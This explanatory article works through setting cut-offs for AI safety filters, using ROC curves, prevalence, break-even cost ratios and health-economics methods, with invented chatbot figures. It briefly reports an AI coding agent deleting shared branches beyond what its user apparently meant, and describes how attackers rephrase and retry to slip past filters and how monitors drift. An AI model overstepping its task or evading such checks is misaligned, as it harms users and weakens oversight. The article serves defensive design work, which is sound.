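# Setting acceptable error rates for AI safety filters when money and reviewers are scarce

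## What a safety filter does and why it makes two kinds of error

A safety filter is an automated check that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm and acts on those with high scores. Companies use these filters when there is far too much traffic for people to read. The filter, often a small AI model, makes two kinds of error. It stops some harmless items and lets some harmful ones through. Its operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. This trade-off is difficult for any organisation, especially one that can pay only a few people to check what the filter catches.

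The safety filters that most people have encountered are in chatbots. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company released in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that detect requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work and answers that provide it. Social media companies use similar filters on posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to file a statement of reasons when it restricts a user's content. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. About 91% of TikTok's statements came from fully automated moderation.

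A newer kind of filter checks what an AI agent does. An agent carries out a task by running commands on a computer, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user to approve them by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier decides whether to approve them instead. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of incident it wants to prevent. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

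The response to a flag varies by company, product and type of content. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company, which makes ChatGPT, typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans an account only in rare cases. If a conversation shows signs of planned violence, trained staff read it in context and may dismiss the flag or ban the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that the company notifies the police when the danger to others is imminent and credible. Anthropic often uses a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that with its Opus 5 model, a request to write an attack on software may go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, while an attempt to extract the model's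 internal reasoning gets no answer. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A false positive there leads to one retry, but the same error rate would ruin long tasks if each false positive ended the session.

### Scores, cut-offs and rates

A filter typically gives each item a score, and the operator picks a cut-off, the score above which the filter acts. Harmful and harmless items can look alike, so their scores overlap and no cut-off can separate them without errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions also know how to make a dangerous request look like ordinary research.

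Wherever the cut-off falls in the range where harmless and harmful items' scores overlap, some harmless items score above it (false positives) and some harmful items score below it (missed harms). Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, and calls this a "safety margin". Some filters give only a yes or a no, so the operator moves the boundary by changing the filter's written instructions. For example, the first check in auto mode has an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".

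Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, a sensitivity of 89%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and reviewers experience it directly. At a precision of 10%, nine of every ten items in their queue are harmless.

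Anthropic measured the tradeoff between the two errors in auto mode. The quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. When a slower check reconsidered everything the first had flagged, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The size of that rise is uncertain because a single action moves the miss rate by about two percentage points. A rise was expected, though, because the second check can only release flagged items and so can't catch harm the first one missed.

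A filter's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The curve starts at zero on both scales, where the filter flags nothing, and ends where it flags everything. Changing the cut-off moves the operator along the curve. To get more sensitivity at the same false positive rate, the operator needs a better filter, which has a higher curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect ranking.

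### A health chatbot with three settings

Users of a hypothetical health-advice chatbot send 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 are seriously harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%. The chatbot's filter has three settings, each a point on the same ROC curve. All the figures in the table are invented, and the counts are per day.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Harms caught | Harms missed | False positives | Precision |
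|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 190 | 10 | 4,990 | about 4% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 160 | 40 | 998 | about 14% |
| Lax | 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | about 100 | about 50% |

The strict setting catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones, yet about 96 of every 100 flags are wrong. This is because 5% of the 99,800 harmless messages is 4,990, while 95% of the 200 harmful ones is only 190. The lax setting wrongly flags just one harmless message in a thousand, but half of its flags are still wrong, and it misses half of the harmful messages. The operator's choice between them should depend on the consequences of each kind of error.

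Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

*odds that a flagged item is harmful = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)*

For the chatbot, the odds before the flag are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. The middle setting multiplies them by 80, which gives 80 to 499, a probability of about 14%. For most flags to be right, the multiplier has to exceed 499, which the lax setting barely does at 500.

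The formula also affects how to interpret a score. A filter is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the items that score 0.9 are harmful. Many scores between 0 and 1 don't have this meaning, and *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a study of tools that look for flaws in the scripts that automate software projects, warns against treating them as probabilities without evidence. Suppose a developer calibrates the chatbot's filter on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1. In real traffic, where the odds start at 1 to 499, the same message has odds of 9 to 499, or a probability of less than 2%. The ROC curve would not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

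### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) holds a filter fixed and changes only the prevalence of attacks. In its example of 100,000 hypothetical interactions, a defence against deepfake fraud stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of honest interactions. If 1% of the interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interventions are correct. That share falls to 8.3% at a prevalence of 0.1% and to 0.9% at 0.01%, while the area under the ROC curve stays the same. To bring the share back up to 47.4% at a prevalence of 0.1%, the defence would have to wrongly intervene in only 0.1% of honest interactions.

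Some of the harms that chatbot companies look for are rarer than those in the invented example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania, but cautions that events this rare are hard to measure. At those rates, the middle setting in the invented example would have a precision of about 4% for suicidal thoughts or intent and less than 1% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI writes in a footnote that to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives".

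The effect also appears in measurements. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%. Only one detector in the main comparison kept its precision above 50% when attacks made up 2% of runs. The detector with the 0.879 AUROC flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. A false positive rate therefore depends on the traffic as well as the filter, so a developer who quotes one without describing the traffic tells a buyer little.

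Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items hide most of this. In the study of script flaws, one tool had a precision of 88% on a balanced set, but with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, its precision would be about 46% if one item in ten were flawed. The tool's false positive rate also rose from 9.5% to 14.9% on historical scripts. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It addresses the first problem, the effect of prevalence on precision, by reporting precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%.

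Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. For the invented chatbot, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate. The lax setting is also 99.8% accurate, while the strict one is only 95% accurate. Yet according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the new reporting templates also include fields for precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues gathered the first results. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall, and YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content.

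X (formerly Twitter) reported 98.8% accuracy, 99.8% precision and 98.7% recall. If those three figures describe a single set of posts, about three-quarters of the posts in it must have broken the rules, and the share in X's ordinary traffic is very unlikely to be that high. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 25% at the invented chatbot's prevalence.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the same trade-off in lie-detector tests for staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test more accurate than the evidence supported. A cut-off low enough to catch 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A cut-off that fails only 39 loyal employees misses 8 of the spies, although it classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly. With the first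 cut-off, managers would have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people, as the National Research Council put it, or pay to investigate everyone who failed. The committee called the choice between the two kinds of error unacceptable and advised against relying on the test.

It also compared polygraph screening with medical screening. Doctors use imperfect tests too, but they only occasionally screen for conditions this rare, and when they do, either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph had no such follow-up. Operators of safety filters are in a position closer to the doctors', because a person or a stronger model can check a flagged message again, though each check costs money.

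That likeness makes health economics a natural source of methods, because medicine has long set cut-offs for imperfect tests under fixed budgets. In England's bowel cancer screening, people post a stool sample to a laboratory, and a blood reading above the cut-off leads to further tests, such as a colonoscopy. England is now lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports a modelled yearly effect of 36% more positive results, 663 more cancers found and 2,017 more high-risk polyps found. Referrals should rise from about 2 to 3 in every 100 people screened, according to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026). The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and the change will take until March 2028 to reach the whole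 country, partly to give screening centres time to recruit staff. The committee's optimal cut-off is 20 micrograms, and Cancer Research UK reports that the committee wants the programme to move towards it over time, taking into account how many colonoscopies and pathology samples the service can handle.

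## From the costs of two errors to a cut-off

Doctors faced this choice long before AI companies did. A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it and risk harming a healthy patient, or wait and risk leaving a sick one untreated. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) worked out how likely the disease has to be before treating is better than waiting. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed how to derive a diagnostic test's cut-off from the doctor's goals, such as limiting harm to health or limiting financial costs. Both ideas apply to safety filters with little change.

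### The break-even probability

Pauker and Kassirer's formula uses two quantities, B and H, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines as differences between outcomes with and without treatment. B is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and H is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. For a filter, B is the benefit of stopping a harmful item and H is the loss from stopping a harmless one.

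Suppose an item has probability p of being harmful. If the filter stops it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × H, because the item may be harmless. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is p × B. The two are equal when p ÷ (1 − p) = H ÷ B, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

*break-even probability = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)*

The operator should stop items above this probability and let through those below it. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the break-even probability is 1/101, or about 1%. The filter should then block even a message that is 98% likely to be innocent. The break-even probability rises to about 9% if a missed harm is 10 times as bad, and to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

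B is easy to overstate because it covers only the damage that a block prevents, and some blocks prevent none. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical formula to treatments that sometimes don't work. If a harmful answer does 150 times the damage of a false positive, but half of the blocked users find the same answer elsewhere, the ratio is only 75.

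Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, where the same outcome enters both the probability and the cost. If a filter's developer defines a harmful message as one that breaks the rules, B is the average damage from all such messages, including the many that cause no harm. If the developer defines it as a message that leads to an injury, B is the full cost of an injury. An operator who uses the second definition and then discounts B because most messages cause no injury has counted the low odds of injury twice.

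Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of a further test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above a higher one, and tests only in between. An operator with human reviewers can likewise allow a message, block it, or send it to a reviewer. The invented chatbot's filter, however, blocks every flagged message automatically, so the calculation below leaves out reviewers' time.

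### The matching point on the ROC curve

The break-even rule works directly on a filter's scores only if they are calibrated, and many are not. An operator who knows the ROC curve and the prevalence can use an equivalent rule. Lowering the cut-off a little raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The gain per item screened is the rise in sensitivity × prevalence × B. The loss is the rise in the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × H. The operator should keep lowering the cut-off until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve has fallen to:

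*slope = ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × (H ÷ B)*

The chatbot receives 499 harmless messages for every harmful one, so at a cost ratio of 100 the break-even slope is 499 ÷ 100, or 4.99. Moving from the lax setting to the middle one raises sensitivity by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.9 points, a slope of about 33. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one raises them by 15 and 4 points, a slope of 3.75. Only the first move has a slope above 4.99, so the middle setting is the best of the three.

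If a false positive costs 1 and a missed harm costs 100, the middle setting has the lowest total cost, at 4,998 a day. The strict setting costs 5,990 (10 missed harms at 100 each, plus 4,990 false positives) and the lax setting costs 10,100. Having no filter would cost 20,000.

Compared with the middle setting, the strict one catches 30 more harmful messages and blocks 3,992 more harmless ones, or 133 for each extra catch. It is therefore better when the cost ratio is above about 133. By the same arithmetic, the lax setting is better when the ratio is below about 15. The ratio depends on value judgements, so nobody can give it to two digits, but an operator who is confident that it lies between 15 and 133 can choose the middle setting.

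Of the 4,022 messages that only the strict setting flags, 30 are harmful. That is 0.75%, which is below the break-even probability of 1%. The strict setting's overall precision can mislead here. About 4% of all the messages it flags are harmful, well above break-even, but that average includes the obvious cases that the middle setting catches anyway.

A change in prevalence alone can change which setting is best. If 300 of the 100,000 daily messages are harmful instead of 200, with the same filter and the same cost ratio of 100, the strict setting has the lowest total cost, at 6,485 against 6,997 for the middle one. With only 20 harmful messages, the lax setting has the lowest total cost, at about 1,100 against 1,400 for the middle one. The best setting switches from lax to middle at a prevalence of about 0.03%, and from middle to strict at about 0.27%. Two operators with the same filter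 and the same values can therefore be right to choose different settings, and one who copies another's setting may be wrong. The break-even probability stays at 1% throughout, but prevalence changes which messages reach it.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors and patients disagree about how bad each error is, so a single ratio rarely suits everyone. Vickers and Elkin designed a method for this situation in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but no lower, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method then calculates the net benefit of a test at each such probability:

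*net benefit = (true positives ÷ items) − (false positives ÷ items) × (break-even probability ÷ (1 − break-even probability))*

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so needs an exchange rate to work out the profit. Here, true positives are the income, false positives are the spending, and the odds at the break-even probability are the exchange rate.

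At a cost ratio of 100, each false positive cancels one hundredth of a true positive. The chatbot's middle setting has 160 true positives and 998 false positives, so its net benefit is about 150 per 100,000 messages. This setting is worth as much as a filter that catches 150 harmful messages and blocks no harmless ones. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 messages at three cost ratios, all calculated from invented figures.

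| Option | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −309 | 140 | 165 |
| Middle | 60 | 150 | 155 |
| Lax | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Flag everything | −9,780 | −798 | −299 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values across all plausible break-even probabilities, with "flag everything" and "flag nothing" as comparisons. In medicine, "flag everything" can be hard to beat. Urologists, for example, routinely biopsy every man whose blood test is above a certain level, so a prediction model has to improve on that practice. In Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical study, 10% of these men have high-grade cancer. At a break-even probability of 10%, their model does better than biopsying them all, and using it is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer.

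For the chatbot, flagging everything is not viable at any of these ratios, so the main alternative to the filter is having no filter. At a ratio of 10, having no filter is better than using the strict setting. A filter that blocks automatically is better than no filter only if its precision is higher than the break-even probability.

The operator has to choose the range of cost ratios before looking at the decision curve. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes researchers who choose it afterwards. In its example, patients and doctors typically choose a biopsy at a break-even probability of around 10%, where a cancer model does worse than giving everyone a biopsy. An author might still recommend using the model at 25% to 50%, because it looks useful there. A company that sells filters could make the same mistake by recommending whichever cut-off makes its product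 look best.

### What accuracy, F1 and 0.5 assume

An operator who never states a cost ratio still uses one. Maximising accuracy, for example, is the same as minimising expected cost when both errors cost the same, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two that weren't about health, where more than half of the papers used it. For the chatbot, equal costs would mean that letting through a seriously harmful message is no worse than blocking a harmless one.

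F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is popular for rare events because it leaves out the many harmless items that the filter correctly lets through. But choosing a setting by F1 can still lead to a bad choice. The F1 of the chatbot's filter is 0.07 at the strict setting, 0.24 at the middle one and 0.50 at the lax one. An operator who maximised F1 would pick the lax setting, which costs twice as much as the middle one at a cost ratio of 100.

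The Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, errs in the opposite direction. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of filters for language models, uses it to set what it calls the optimal cut-off. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. At the chatbot's prevalence, a slope of 1 implies a cost ratio of 499, so the operator would choose the strict setting. More generally, *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) treats the Youden index as a measure of a model's accuracy and net benefit as a measure of its usefulness.

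Many filters come with a default cut-off of 0.5. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare events, gives 0.5 as the cut-off that minimises the total number of errors, and replaces it with a ratio of costs when the errors differ in importance. At a cost ratio of 100, a cut-off of 0.5 on calibrated scores would let through a message with a 40% chance of serious harm. If the scores are uncalibrated, 0.5 doesn't correspond to any fixed probability of harm.

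Summary scores also hide differences between filters. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares its own filter with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, on harmful requests. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the Iris filter caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues built both the Iris filter and the test, so the test may overstate the gap.

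The cause they give is plausible, however, and other work supports it. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a filter of this type with 99.8% of its scores at the two extremes. The filter kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity when held to a false positive rate of 1%. Its operator could calculate the ideal cut-off but have no way to set it. Ovalle and colleagues advise anyone using their filter to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose a cut-off using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

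### When the cost ratio is uncertain

Operators can also compare filters without a fixed cost ratio by using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the score and the truth, with harmful items counted as 1 and harmless ones as 0. Flores and colleagues explain that it equals the average expected cost over every possible break-even probability from 0 to 100%, if the operator sets the best cut-off for each. That range is far too wide, because half of it covers cases in which a false positive is worse than a missed harm, and cost ratios between 50 and 200 make up only about 1.5% of it.

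Their solution is a bounded Brier score, which averages over only a plausible range of cut-offs. In their example, doctors disagree about whether to offer the drug tamoxifen once a patient's breast cancer risk reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% risk had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, but the best bounded score over the disputed range.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) connects this work to decision curves and to cost curves, a computer-science method that plots expected cost against the relative cost of the two errors. If the operator sets the cut-off at the break-even probability, the cost curve becomes a "Brier curve", and the area under it is the Brier score. Decision curves and Brier curves favour the same filter at any single cost ratio. They can disagree when averaged over several ratios,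 because a decision curve holds the cost of a missed harm fixed, while a Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs fixed.

That difference can change the chatbot's setting. Suppose the operator thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 50 or 300. If a false positive has a fixed cost of 1 and the cost of a missed harm is uncertain, the average cost is 6,740 for the strict setting and 7,998 for the middle one. If a missed harm has a fixed cost of 1 and the cost of a false positive is uncertain, the averages are 68 for the strict setting and 52 for the middle one, so the middle setting is better. The operator therefore has to say which cost is uncertain. For serious harms, it is more likely to be the cost of the harm, which favours the strict setting in this example.

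### A ceiling on one error instead

Organisations that would rather not name a cost ratio can cap the rate of one kind of error and, within that limit, minimise the other. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this rule for hypothesis tests. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the cap in those tests is a convention, usually 5%. The chatbot's operator would choose the middle setting if it capped the false positive rate at 1%, and the strict setting if it instead capped the share of harmful messages missed at 5%.

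Huang (2026) argues in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that the rule suits medical screening because some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. The rule also helps when prevalence is unknown or changes quickly, because neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate depends directly on how many items are harmful. This is also a weakness, because if harmful messages became ten times as common, a ceiling on false positives would keep the chatbot at the middle setting even though the case for the strict one would be much stronger.

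Expected cost is a better guide than a ceiling on one error rate when an operator can roughly bound the cost ratio and the prevalence, and when errors are numerous enough to add up. A ceiling is defensible when a law or contract fixes one error rate, when prevalence is too unstable to estimate, or when it would be wrong to trade one group's safety for another's convenience. Even then, the operator should work out which cost ratios the ceiling implies. For example, a 0.1% ceiling on false positives would put the chatbot on the lax setting, which is the best choice only if a missed serious harm is less than 15 times as bad as a blocked harmless message.

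Ceilings are also hard to keep, because a filter that meets one in a sample may still exceed it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice of choosing the cut-off at which the sample error rate just meets the ceiling. They found that the true error rate exceeded the ceiling in about half of 1,000 simulated data sets, and they recommend leaving a margin whose size depends on how many examples the developer has kept out of training.

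By their formula, a developer needs at least 59 harmful examples to be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than 5% of harmful items. With exactly 59, the cut-off has to be at the lowest score among them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes a cut-off at the lowest score of any known harmful item as a "zero-miss" guarantee on the observed data. With 59 examples, that cut-off would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the filter misses no more than 5% of new harmful items.

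*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) instead sets a ceiling on the share of harmful items among those that the filter lets through. If scores were perfectly calibrated, an operator could set the cut-off equal to the ceiling. In tests on six datasets, that shortcut and another method without a statistical margin exceeded the ceiling in roughly half of the settings, while a method with a margin exceeded it in 7.8%. Between 44% and 67% of the items in those datasets were positive, but only 0.2% of the chatbot's messages are harmful, so the chatbot needs a much lower ceiling. Its operator could meet a 5% ceiling with the filter switched off.

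The other danger is that the error rate without a ceiling grows very large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and proposes leaving some cases undecided so that both error rates stay low among the cases that are decided. This helps a filter only if someone is available to decide the remaining cases.

Whichever rule an operator uses, the cut-off needs regular checks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that read a language model's internal activity. They set each cut-off for a 1% false positive rate and then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer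 who monitored only that number would have missed the problem. After a rise of that size, the filter would block about 15,000 of the chatbot's harmless messages a day instead of 998. Resetting the cut-off on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

### Where expected-cost reasoning is weakest

Attackers adapt their messages to get past a filter, which the calculations so far don't account for. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that one widely used filter flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of deliberate attacks on AI agents, at similar false positive rates. An operator who takes sensitivity from tests on curated violations will underestimate the cost of missed harms.

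Attackers can also try again. Suppose someone sends the chatbot five versions of a harmful request, and the filter's chance of catching each is independent of the others. At the middle setting, which catches 80% of single harmful messages, at least one version gets through 67% of the time, compared with 23% at the strict setting. After 20 attempts, these figures rise to 99% and 64%. Against very persistent attackers, a stricter cut-off therefore helps less than the ROC curve suggests, while ordinary users still face all the extra false positives. The operator may do better to count flags per account than to lower the cut-off.

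Harms may also arrive together, but this doesn't change the expected number of misses. A filter that misses 40 harmful messages every day and one that misses 400 on every tenth day have the same average. The formula goes wrong when total harm isn't proportional to the number of errors, for example if 400 people get the same dangerous dosing advice on one day and overwhelm the local hospitals. False positives can compound too. One blocked question is a nuisance, but a nurse whose questions the filter blocks every day may stop using the chatbot and lose its benefits.

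Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to account for, because the choice of setting can depend on a guess about a tiny probability. Suppose a missed harm usually costs 100 times as much as a false positive but occasionally leads to a disaster that costs a billion times as much as a false positive. If that happens once in 100 million misses, it adds 10 to the average ratio, and the middle setting is still the cheapest. If it happens once in 10 million, it adds 100, and the strict setting becomes the cheapest. The operator can't learn from experience which rate is right, because at 40 misses a day, 10 million misses would take almost 700 years. If the ratio passed about 9,500, the cheapest option would be to block every message, in effect closing the service.

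Ignoring the catastrophe would be no more rational, since that sets its probability to zero. It is better to separate the few kinds of message that could contribute to a disaster from the rest. Ovalle and colleagues' filter, for example, scores each message separately for 14 categories of harm, so an operator can set a different cut-off for each category. For the catastrophic categories, the operator could cap misses and accept many more false positives, because these would affect a small share of the traffic. Ordinary medical questions could keep a cut-off based on expected cost.

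## Putting a value on missed harms and false positives

The break-even rule sets a cut-off from a cost ratio, which somebody has to supply. For a health chatbot, that means comparing injuries with blocked questions and reviewers' wages. Health economists make similar comparisons when advising which treatments a limited budget should cover.

### What each error costs and who pays

A missed harm can lead to injury, death or crime. The victims, such as users who took a dangerous dose or strangers whom a user defrauded, bear most of the loss. Hospitals and police forces pay for part of the aftermath. The operator may pay nothing unless a court, a regulator or a journalist connects the harm to its product.

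When a filter produces a false positive, the user doesn't get the help they wanted. Someone with an ordinary question about a child's fever may wait too long or turn to a worse source. A programmer may lose an afternoon's work, and someone wrongly flagged as a criminal or a suicide risk may be distressed. If staff check each flag, the operator also pays for their time.

A single product can have high rates of both missed harms and false positives. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of serious emergencies and advised immediate care for 64.8% of people who were safe. Its suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones.

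Operators are likely to undercount false positives. The victim of a missed harm can complain, sue or talk to the press. A user whose question is blocked may reword it or leave, and nobody records what the answer would have been worth. Each loss is also small, so the total is clear only when someone adds up thousands of them.

Health services have the same problem when they buy expensive medicines. The patients who receive a new drug are easy to find, but nobody can identify the ones who waited longer for a scan because the money was spent on the drug. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) calls these losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent".

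### Measuring lost health

Economists need a common unit to compare a death with a fortnight of worry. One such unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equivalent to one year in perfect health. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a person spends in each state of health by a weight, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death. NICE, the body that decides which medicines England's health service should fund, prefers weights from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and a formula converts their answers into a weight. The formula is based on how bad members of the public say different states of health would be.

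A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures a loss instead. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of introducing subsidised malaria rapid diagnostic tests* calculates it in the standard way, by adding the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with disability, with the latter weighted by severity. Averting one DALY is roughly as good as gaining one QALY. The weights differ somewhat, but not enough to matter for the calculations below.

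These units can measure the harm of a false positive. Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, modelled AI systems that read mammograms. A woman with a false positive goes through more imaging and possibly a biopsy, which lowers her quality of life by 0.14 for two weeks. She loses about 0.005 QALYs, or two days of perfect health.

In the same model, one more percentage point of specificity (the share of healthy women the test correctly clears) gained 4.99 QALYs per 10,000 women. One more point of sensitivity gained 8 to 25, depending on how sensitive the screening already was. About 0.6% of the women have cancer, so these figures imply that a missed cancer is roughly 270 to 830 times as bad as a false positive.

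Hendrix also tried a shortcut based on current practice. Radiologists miss about one cancer and raise about 109 false alarms per 1,000 women, so Hendrix treated 100 false alarms per missed cancer as acceptable and chose cut-offs by decision curve analysis. For 24 of the 28 AI systems, those cut-offs produced significantly fewer QALYs than the best available ones. This is probably because the number of each kind of error depends on prevalence and test quality as well as on how bad each error is. So an operator whose filter makes 25 false positives for every missed harm can't conclude that a missed harm is 25 times as bad as a false positive.

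### What a year of healthy life should cost

Once health effects are in one unit, they can be compared with money using the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. This is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra health it produces, both relative to the next best alternative. A health system compares this ratio with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it should pay to avert one DALY.

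Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016) argue in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* that the threshold should equal the opportunity cost, meaning what the same money would achieve elsewhere in the health system. Suppose a system can gain one QALY for every $1,000 it spends, and a new programme gains one for $100. Moving $1,000 to the new programme loses one QALY and gains ten. Moving money to a programme that costs $2,000 per QALY would lose two QALYs for each one gained.

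Net health benefit puts the same comparison into one number:

*net health benefit = DALYs averted − (cost ÷ cost-effectiveness threshold)*

The last term is the health other people lose because the money is no longer available for their care. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* uses this measure to judge whether bonuses for family doctors do more good than spending the money elsewhere.

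England has the best-known threshold and some of the most detailed evidence on opportunity cost, but the two don't match. In 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised its standard range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The new range applies to technology appraisals, which are mostly of medicines, and NICE expects it to allow three to five more medicines a year.

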